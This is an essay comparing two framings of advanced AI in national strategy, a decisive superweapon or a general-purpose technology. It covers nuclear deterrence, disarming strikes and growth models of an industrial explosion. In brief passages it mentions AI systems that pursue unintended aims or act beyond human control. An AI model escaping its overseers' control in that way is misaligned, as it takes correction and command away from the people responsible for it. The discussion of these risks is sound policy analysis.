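# AGI as a superweapon or a general-purpose technology: how the framing shapes national strategy

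## Two descriptions of advanced AI and the strategies they recommend

Writers on national strategy tend to describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in one of two ways. Some treat it as a decisive weapon, like the atomic bomb, and expect the first state with a sufficiently capable system to gain a military dominance that others cannot offset in time. Others treat it as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that changes national power mainly by spreading through the economy and the armed forces. The two descriptions lead to nearly opposite advice. A government that expects a superweapon should hurry, keep its work secret and deny rivals the means to catch up, while one that expects a general-purpose technology should train its workers, sell abroad and get the technology into routine use.

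### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related terms, and the choice among them can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look late, but much of the 69-year gap reflects the difference between what machines can do and what an economy has them do, which matters throughout the strategic dispute. In exercises that RAND researchers ran in 2024, the players' policy recommendations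 varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, can be used almost everywhere and produces its benefits through complementary innovations, meaning the new products, skills and working methods that people build around it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors into routine use across firms, agencies and armed forces. People who compare advanced AI to the bomb see diffusion mostly as a security leak, while those who compare it to electricity see it as the source of national power.

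A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, because the holder may also have to be safe from any attack that others could mount later.

Nuclear powers hide submarines at sea and put missiles on mobile launchers so that enough of their nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. This is called a second-strike capability. When two rivals both have it, neither can destroy the other without being destroyed itself, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction, and so neither can dictate terms. An AI system would therefore give its owner a decisive military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival only if it broke the rival's ability to retaliate, for example by locating the submarines,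 intercepting the missiles or cutting the links that carry the order to fire.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to a race between states

The weapon framing is older than the present rivalry between the United States and China, and is usually traced to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Wilks (2019) quotes the core of the argument in full in a lecture at Gresham College. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added a condition, which later strategists have sometimes dropped, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell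 us how to keep it under control".

That argument does not concern states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added competition in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether a single project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. According to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one. Historically, such gaps have run from a few months to a few years, a lead that would matter much only if the technology moved very fast. If a system goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in a few weeks, a rival three months behind has barely begun when the leader finishes. Bostrom thought that a project with such a lead might form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the global level, and that governments which saw an intelligence explosion coming might well want to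 monitor the projects or take them over.

Grace printed a reply by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which is still one of the clearest statements of the other side. Christiano argued that new technologies usually diffuse. A small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it normally earns more by selling or leasing its invention than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That figure depends heavily on the size of the team. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, puts American private investment in AI at $109 billion for 2024, and a project with all of that money would need only about a ninetyfold gain by the same arithmetic. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very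 fast jump in capability, especially one that surprised most of the world, would produce a decisive advantage. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

A decade later the argument reached Washington. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, argued that a lead of only months could be decisive. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) took up that recommendation and argued that the government should be more involved in securing the laboratories because the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading ones.

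Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the "dominance doctrine" and describe its causal chain. AI systems first take over most of the work of AI research, so a small lead compounds. The leader then turns its research advantage into military technology: drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's retaliation, and missile defences good enough to undermine mutual assured destruction. Finally, the leader can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself and shut down their AI programmes, by threat or by force. Some proponents hope to stop before that last step. They want a coalition of democracies to get so far ahead that China and others accept a non-proliferation deal. These proponents don't confidently predict that the coalition will win, and Amadori and colleagues observe that the plan therefore serves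 mainly as a reason to compete harder.

Sarma and colleagues raise a more cautious version of the same concern in the RAND review. They endorse no particular forecast, but they want defence planners to prepare for the early arrival of AGI even if the planners think it unlikely, as they would for a war over Taiwan. One can accept that advice without believing that AGI would work like a bomb.

### From the dynamo to an "enabling" technology

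The second framing comes from economic history. In the late 1980s economists were puzzled that computers had improved so quickly while measured productivity grew so slowly. Paul David addressed this puzzle in a 1989 working paper, *Computer and Dynamo*, by comparing two "general purpose engines", the computer and the electric dynamo. In History News Network's retelling, *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Steam-powered factories drove a whole line of machines from one engine. Owners who only replaced that engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work to suit.

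Bresnahan and Trajtenberg turned the idea into a formal model in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; journal version 1995). Suppose the technology is a computer chip. A better chip raises the return on writing new software, and better software raises the return on improving the chip. If the two industries deal only at arm's length, neither captures the full benefit it creates for the other, and both innovate "too little, too late". A country can therefore own the best underlying technology and still gain relatively little from it.

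Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, popularised the comparison of AI with electricity, and Michael Horowitz brought it into security studies in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Horowitz classes AI as an enabler, closer to the combustion engine than to a missile, because the same technique serves many ends. Image recognition, for example, can sort both holiday photographs and the drone video that the American military collects. He argues that how organisations use an invention is what matters. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a base for spotter planes that would help its battleships. The American and Japanese navies made it a floating airfield and changed naval war. Horowitz adds that technologies with commercial uses spread faster than purely military ones, which reduces the advantage of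 being first. He allows that the leaders would keep more of their lead if computing costs priced out all but the richest countries, or if the important military uses needed research that no civilian firm would do.

Horowitz and Bostrom could both be right, because they wrote about different kinds of AI. Horowitz wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one deliberately limited task, and set general intelligence aside as too uncertain. Bostrom wrote about a system that can design its own successor. More recent writers have extended the electricity comparison to advanced AI. They include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", and Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who study how general-purpose technologies shift the balance of power.

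The comparison with electricity does not imply that AI matters less, because few weapons have shifted power between states as much as the industrial revolution did. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives figures for that shift (CNAS 2021). In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of world manufacturing output, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China six and India less than two, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. However, the shift took more than a century, and no single state brought it about by reaching a threshold first.

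### Opposite prescriptions

The table gives each framing's advice in its pure form. Few actual strategists would sign a whole column.

| | Superweapon framing | General-purpose framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the technology | The state, or a few laboratories under its protection | Many competing firms, with government as a large customer |
| Secrecy | Guard models, methods and staff like weapons secrets | Share widely so that users learn; keep secrets for specific military uses |
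| Speed | Reach the threshold first, even at great cost to other programmes | Move steadily; slow adoption costs more than a short lag in invention |
| Rivals' access | Deny them chips, models and expertise | Sell where sales build lasting markets; restrict a short list of military items |
| Allies | Partners in denial, who share the benefits after victory | Markets, suppliers and sources of talent |
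| Safety | Keep the system obedient and thieves out, without losing the lead | Test and regulate use by use; build resilience to accidents and misuse |
| What counts as winning | A decisive strategic advantage | Higher productivity and better armed forces over decades |

The two strategies are hardest for a government to combine when it decides how much access rivals should have. Selling a chip to a competitor brings revenue and influence if AI is a general-purpose technology, but adds to an enemy's arsenal if AI is a superweapon.

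### Positions in between

Many people hold views from both columns. Webster, an energy and security specialist at the Atlantic Council, sorts the American debate into three camps. "Sprinters" expect AGI soon and think the first country to get it will probably keep its advantage permanently. They would build huge data centres to train models, hoard advanced chips, hinder Chinese development and guard even the facility at Spruce Pine that produces ultra-pure quartz for semiconductors. To pay for this, the Pentagon might have to scrap a new fighter or attack submarine. If AGI did not arrive, the country would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China consolidated its lead in industry.

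"Marathoners" expect large changes that come unevenly, sector by sector. They care less about training models than about inference, the running of finished models. They therefore favour smaller data centres near users, more solar power and batteries, a better grid, and close ties with India for its talent. According to Webster, this camp is dominant among experts in both the United States and China. "Skeptics" think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all. They fear overbuilding and would rather spend the money on ships and long-range weapons.

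The sprinters match the superweapon column fairly well. Marathoners and skeptics are both closer to the general-purpose technology column, but they disagree sharply about how much to spend. Some marathoners might also hedge by preparing for a giant state-scale data centre in case the sprint turns out to be real. Webster recommends the marathon "for now" because it is the easiest course to scale up or down. That advice relies on an August 2025 judgement that AGI was unlikely in the near term, which looks considerably weaker at the end of 2026.

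Individuals are also hard to classify. Webster counts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the sprinters, while Amadori and colleagues find that essays by both men describe a future in which AI automates most jobs but leaves the economic and geopolitical order intact. One explanation is self-interest. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, points out that AI companies, defence contractors and procurement offices all gain from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory in a race to superintelligence. They do have this incentive, but it doesn't show whether such a victory is a real prospect. Webster makes roughly this reply, and adds that some national security officials are sprinters for technical reasons.

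*National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a different kind of middle position. It argues that great innovations change what power consists of. Railways benefited countries rich in the raw materials of steel, and algorithms that need large amounts of data may likewise favour states that already watch their populations closely. On this view, the change could be as large and as slow as the industrial revolution, and a government that asks only how to make its existing forces ten percent better will miss most of it.

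### Four questions that divide the framings

The superweapon framing depends on four assumptions: capability turns into power quickly, the lead lasts, there is a threshold past which rivals cannot respond, and the owner controls the system. If someone gave each assumption a 70 percent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 24 percent. They aren't independent, since very fast self-improvement would make the first three more likely together. And even a one-in-four chance of subjugation would alarm any defence ministry. Still, each assumption can fail separately, and the outcome would differ depending on which one failed.

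Sarma and colleagues separate three stages of technological change: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society measurably changes. In American manufacturing, the gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. AI may well be faster, because software spreads over existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and because capable systems might help with their own deployment. Some dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks, can also be used straight from the laboratory, without wide deployment. Drone fleets need factories, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that an AI lead would soon produce enough weapons to be decisive.

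How long a lead lasts depends on whether the leader can use its AI to advance research faster than rivals can copy it. A competitor that steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, can close the gap at once if it has the skill and computing power to use and improve them.

Even if one state gained a long lead, its rivals might still be able to retaliate. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power, which would be close to the opposite of dominance. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states would consider sabotage and military attack to avoid subjugation. A race could therefore turn violent before anyone had won it.

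Good made control a condition in 1965, and Amadori and colleagues identify it as the issue that divides the dominance doctrine from what they call the "extinction doctrine". The two doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They disagree about misalignment, the case in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A state that won the race without being able to control its system would have built a superweapon that nobody commanded. *The Manhattan Trap* argues against racing at all, because the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous.

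## From an AI lead to military superiority

A chapter of Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness gives the fullest public account of how a lead in AI would become a military lead. It argues that automated researchers would speed up military research, which would produce new weapons. The leading country would equip its forces with these weapons in quantity and could then disarm a rival, even a nuclear-armed one. The earlier steps now have a fair amount of evidence behind them, but there is very little for the last, and the argument for complete dominance depends on it.

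### Faster research

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army that began the twentieth century with horses and rifles would have had stealth aircraft within a few years. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions" that could slow progress, but he thinks a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike capabilities.

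Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead of a few decades would be enough for military superiority. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, time to dig in, and at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors and tank sights, which he equates with a lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could have the same effect.

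The comparison supports the modest claim that a large technological gap can decide a conventional war very quickly. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and American pilots had trouble finding its mobile Scud missile launchers, which is a counterexample to the later links in the argument. Strategists still cite this case, according to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

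There is better evidence that AI speeds up research. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, compares recent results with the earlier pace of progress in three fields that matter to defence. Predictions of the most complex protein structures improved from about 14 to 32 percent accuracy between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, they would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that better hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045. AI has also identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the old rate of 2,500 a year.

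These advances speed up calculation and prediction, but a predicted compound still needs much more work before it can be used in a tank's armour. Generous and colleagues expect the largest gains on problems that need expert knowledge but have answers that are easy to check, such as breaking codes or identifying undersea vehicles. Paying half a dozen mathematicians to pursue one long-shot idea might cost a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so the search can be worthwhile even if nearly all of them fail. As of November 2025, the three researchers knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They add that a government that had made one would keep it secret, so the absence of news offers little reassurance.

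### Two degrees of superweapon

The new weapons are mostly conjecture, but they can be grouped by what they would have to achieve. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, which might give its owner one of two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the owner's mercy.

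Their candidates for subnuclear dominance are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A strategic monopoly would require more, such as sensors that can find submarines anywhere in the ocean, AI that pinpoints every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that can stop any retaliatory strike. They also allow for "unknown unknowns", which is reasonable because nobody in 1900 could have listed the weapons of 1945, but there is no way to test a claim about weapons nobody can describe.

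The best-known example from RAND falls in the subnuclear class. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a hacking capability so good that a "splendid first cyber strike" would completely disable a retaliatory cyberstrike. The victim's missiles, however, might still work. Mitre's other four problems are systemic shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who learn to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act as independent agents beyond human control, and instability from the race itself. On systemic shifts, Mitre observes that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first. Mitre therefore uses both framings in the same short testimony and asks defence planners to prepare for either.

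Subnuclear dominance would still be very valuable, especially against states without nuclear weapons, but its limits against a nuclear power are already visible. The policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss the case of Russia in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Russia's economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's and its conventional forces are far weaker, yet the United States has limited leverage over anything Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

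### How much of a lead reaches the armed forces

A discovery in a laboratory wins no battles until the weapon is in service. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let L be the lead in calendar years, and let r be the years' worth of ordinary military progress that the leader actually fields in each calendar year. The fielded gap is then

G = L × r

If the leader's forces modernise at ten times the ordinary pace (r = 10), a two-year lead produces a 20-year gap, at the bottom of Aschenbrenner's Gulf War range. This is roughly the pace he assumes, a century of progress in a decade. If procurement and testing hold r down to 2, the same lead produces a gap of only 4 years, however fast the laboratories work, and a Gulf War gap would require a lead of 10 to 15 years. These figures somewhat overstate the leader's advantage, because the rival also keeps modernising. If the two forces start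 level and the rival modernises at the ordinary pace, a two-year lead produces a gap of 18 years at r = 10 and 2 years at r = 2.

The value of r might be as low as 2 if AI speeds up only the design and analysis of weapons. Suppose that a new missile takes ten years, five for design and analysis and five for building and testing. AI that did the design and analysis instantly would at most halve the time. A tenfold gain would mean cutting the total to one year, which would require faster factories and test ranges as well. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, accepts that it applies to weapons research, because even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run the experiments.

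There is good evidence that large weapons reach service slowly. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If the leader began building a submarine on that schedule the day it acquired its new AI, and a rival acquired the same AI two years later, the submarine would enter service nine years after the rival caught up.

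For drones, by contrast, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Ukrainian manufacturers work directly with front-line units and produce new designs in weeks. Ukraine expects to build ten million drones in 2026, while a Pentagon plan of December 2025 aimed to produce 300,000 by 2027. Ferguson concludes that the political and organisational ability to deploy such systems may matter more than the AI itself. In the model, r depends on the weapon and the country as well as on the AI, and the country with the best AI could easily have the lower r.

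The limit largely does not apply to software weapons, so hacking is the most plausible route from a short lead to a sudden advantage. AI models have already found serious vulnerabilities. But *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), a paper for Perry World House, points out that even Russia, with every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, has not disabled Ukrainian society. An AI would also have no reliable way into systems that are physically disconnected from outside networks.

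More generally, Weisiger thinks strategists overstate the advantages of being first. In Ukraine, each new drone has prompted a countermeasure, from targeted jamming to simple netting. Firepower is so heavy that no system survives for long, so the rate of resupply limits what even a brilliantly commanded force can do. Weisiger expects AGI to widen the kind of gap seen in Iraq between modern and unprepared armies, but to bring smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks AGI. This seems right for a war that lasts months, but it applies less to a single surprise attack, which gives the victim no time to adapt.

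### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would probably be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. He suggests that better sensors could locate the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He offers no detailed engineering for these ideas. They are conjectures about what a much greater intelligence could invent, so we can assess them only by asking how hard it would be to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

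The main difficulty is that the attacker has to find every target. If it must destroy 100 submarines, launchers and silos, and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all is only about 37 percent. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a sensor that finds one submarine may well find the others, and a flaw in the sensor could make it miss them all.

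Seawater blocks nearly all radar, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. This is mainly because navies can install and maintain new sensors much more easily near their own coasts than off a distant enemy's, so these sensors should protect submarines sooner than they threaten them. China and Russia keep their submarines in defended home waters, while American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

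Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, treats the problem as an old contest between hiders and finders. Advanced AI could help finders detect minute temperature disturbances in the sea or the faint wake of a submarine. It could also help hiders by running underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature, or by splicing false images into a satellite feed. Rehman expects the advantage to swing back and forth, with leads short-lived and hard to assess at the time. On this view, AI distorts nuclear deterrence but does not end it. Hiders also have cheap options that need no AI. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and dummy vehicles, which give an attacker more targets to watch and perhaps strike.

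Weisiger offers a more general reason for doubt, drawn from game theory, which is that competent adversaries make themselves unpredictable. If someone hides a coin in either hand at random, even a perfect genius will guess correctly only half the time. An X-ray machine would be right every time, however, and Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would invent the equivalent. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike while nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. They are easier to hide today, but the argument assumes that superintelligence would not change this, which is the point in dispute.

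Recent wars offer a partial test. In Operation Rising Lion, in June 2025, Israel drew on years of intelligence work and on drones it had smuggled into Iran. It claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force according to CSIS. In the 2026 war, the United States and Israel carried out thousands of strikes. More than a month in, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*, American agencies estimated that about half of the launchers were intact, while Israeli officials put the operational share at 25 percent, not counting buried ones. KQ2 reported that the launchers were hard to track because Iranian crews moved after firing. By May, the United States estimated that about 70 percent of mobile launchers were still in the field, according to The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

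These estimates disagree, but none is close to the near-total destruction that a disarming strike requires, even though the attackers had weeks rather than minutes. The test is imperfect. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher whose exact position is unknown, and an attacker with far better AI might have found more launchers. But Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation, so its enemies could miss some launchers without risking a nuclear attack.

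The survivability of nuclear forces also varies by country, and China's forces are more vulnerable than its new silos suggest. CSIS modelled an American nuclear strike and expected no Chinese silo to survive today, and at most two or three silo-based missiles to survive in 2035. China's submarines are noisy, and in a crisis they would probably have to stay in waters from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States. In the 2030s, even with China on high alert, at most 22 mobile launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads might remain. China would be this vulnerable even if the United States did not have AGI. CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds that both Russia and China appear to think they are vulnerable to American nuclear pre-emption.

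CSIS still judges such a strike very difficult, partly because the United States would have to keep much of its arsenal in reserve against Russia. Thirty warheads would also devastate American cities. But if the model is roughly right, China's deterrent is already partly vulnerable, and AI would only have to find a couple of dozen more launchers or intercept their missiles.

### The cost of a disarming strike

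The most detailed argument that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence does not rely on superintelligence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker must achieve together: prevent the defender from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that expense has been a bigger obstacle than physics. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's wake, laser satellites might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow them once found. Very accurate, low-yield warheads might cut the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make it easier for leaders to consider a strike.

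The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender is at a tenfold disadvantage. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude by the mid-2030s, because so much of that cost is engineering, paperwork and management. But a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale's example of a ratio that favours the defender uses a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold cut.

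The supporting figures alone also don't establish a tenfold saving. At the two space-launch companies Pimpale examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and overheads make up about half to two-thirds of spending. Eliminating these expenses entirely would cut the product's cost to between a half and a third of its current level. Any further saving has to come from production and components. Pimpale gives a good example of this potential in a satellite's star tracker, which can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. A tenfold saving is therefore conceivable, but it requires AI to cut costs all the way down the supply chain.

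Missile defence from orbit is also limited because, at any moment, most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay that takes superintelligence as given, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Pimpale's longer piece envisages about 100,000 interceptors, which by that estimate could stop roughly 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and far fewer modern ones. This might be enough for the 22 launchers left over in the CSIS model, but not if the defender fired hundreds of missiles on warning.

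Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to build these forces after gaining a sufficient AI lead, and puts the current American lead over China at seven months. The lead would therefore have to grow several times over and then last, while the rival expanded its arsenal or tried to sabotage the leader's AI. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because better AI helps to build better AI. At the end of 2026, the mid-2030s date for AI that can automate most programming already looks too late. Earlier automation could bring the start of the programme forward, but launching satellites and building interceptors would still take years.

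### Certainty and time

Nuclear arsenals have been partly vulnerable at times before. According to Glaser's summary of their work, Cold War analysts concluded that neither superpower could take away the other's ability to retaliate. Yet for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines. Pimpale also cites a secret 1983 study that found, on generous assumptions, that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, though the United States never attempted such a strike.

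One reason for restraint is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system that reported, with complete certainty, the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. A cyberattack on the enemy's command network is also hard to rehearse, because a test on the real network could look like the start of a war. Even cutting the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may order the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger a response if its leaders were dead.

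A leader with a very large technological advantage might be less cautious. Most of the reassuring evidence also assumes that the rival has time to respond. Stefanick's forecast covers 20 years of more or less ordinary progress, but at r = 10 a leader would make that much progress in two years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a sudden jump in AI could change their conclusions.

A rival's ability to keep up would then depend largely on whether it had advanced AI of its own. The forum essay argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent even after winning the race to AGI. China could use its own AI to improve its forces enough to leave an attacker uncertain, which would give China time to improve them further. Russia has a larger arsenal but almost no AI industry, so the same delay would help it much less. The essay predicts that the leading powers would not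 need to disarm Russia, because their economies could outgrow Russia's until nuclear weapons were its only remaining source of influence.

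## From an AI lead to economic dominance

If AI made one country's economy grow much faster than its rivals' for long enough, that country could outproduce them in ordinary weapons and almost everything else, and might dominate them without needing a new weapon. AI would be working as a general-purpose technology in factories, offices and laboratories, but its effect would resemble a superweapon's. The researcher Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

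Take a country with 26 percent of world output, about the American share. Suppose its economy grows by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. It passes the rest combined after t years, where

0.26 × 1.30^t = 0.74 × 1.03^t

This gives t ≈ 4.5. Half of world output is not yet domination, and a 90 percent share would take about 14 years. If the others copy the technology and match the leader's growth after three years, the leader's share would stop at about 41 percent. With a lead of only seven months, Pimpale's estimate of the current American lead over China, it would stop at 29 percent.

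The leader therefore has to maintain a very large gap in growth rates for years. Writers on AI often call growth above 30 percent a year "explosive". For comparison, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the peak growth rates of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century at around 12 percent.

### When machines replace workers

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models that economists use for this question. In a simple version, output depends on capital, labour and ideas:

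Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour, and A is the level of technology, which rises as people find new ideas. The exponent α measures how much of production depends on capital, and is about a third today. Another equation describes how fast technology improves:

g = c × K^ξ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of A, and c is a constant that includes the fixed number of human researchers. The exponent ξ measures how much adding machines speeds up research, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances.

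Suppose technology improves by 1 percent. Output rises by 1 percent, and if the country invests a constant share of it, capital eventually rises too. The extra capital raises output again, which pays for still more capital, and so on until capital is about 1/(1−α) percent higher. That speeds up research by ξ/(1−α) percent, while the better technology makes further ideas β percent harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if

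ξ/(1−α) > β

Workers don't multiply when output rises, but machines do. Replacing labour with machines in production raises α, and replacing it in research raises ξ.

One well-known estimate of the returns to research, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, corresponds to β = 3 if machines do all the research and ξ = 1. With α at a third, the left-hand side is 1.5, so automating research alone would not make growth explode. With the same β, growth would accelerate once α passed two-thirds. This threshold is very uncertain. Another estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite, which allows for a decline in researchers' average ability as their numbers grew, would lower the threshold to 0.4. In semiconductors, returns to research have been so high that automating research might be enough by itself to make growth explode.

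The number of automated researchers could rise quickly. According to Trammell and Korinek, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. Economists disagree about what these virtual researchers would achieve. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and automates 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years.

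By contrast, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, find that faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario, because physical tasks still hold research back. They leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and regard their figure as a likely lower bound. Korinek is an author of both papers, so the gap comes more from different assumptions than from rival schools of economics.

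### Factories that build factories

If machines can do all the work of production, α reaches 1 and the economy can grow quickly without new ideas, because machines build more machines. Davidson and others call this an industrial explosion. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of its speed.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers replaced workers. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steelworks, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and a machinery maker needs steel. From these tables, and from how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out, he calculated the fastest rate at which the whole economy could expand. With production methods otherwise unchanged from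 2017, physical output would double roughly every year at that maximum rate. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, partly because extra factories would be useless without workers to staff them. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

The calculation assumes cheap robots. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. But the result doesn't depend heavily on that price. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder finds that the economy still doubles in just over two years if robots and computing both cost ten times as much.

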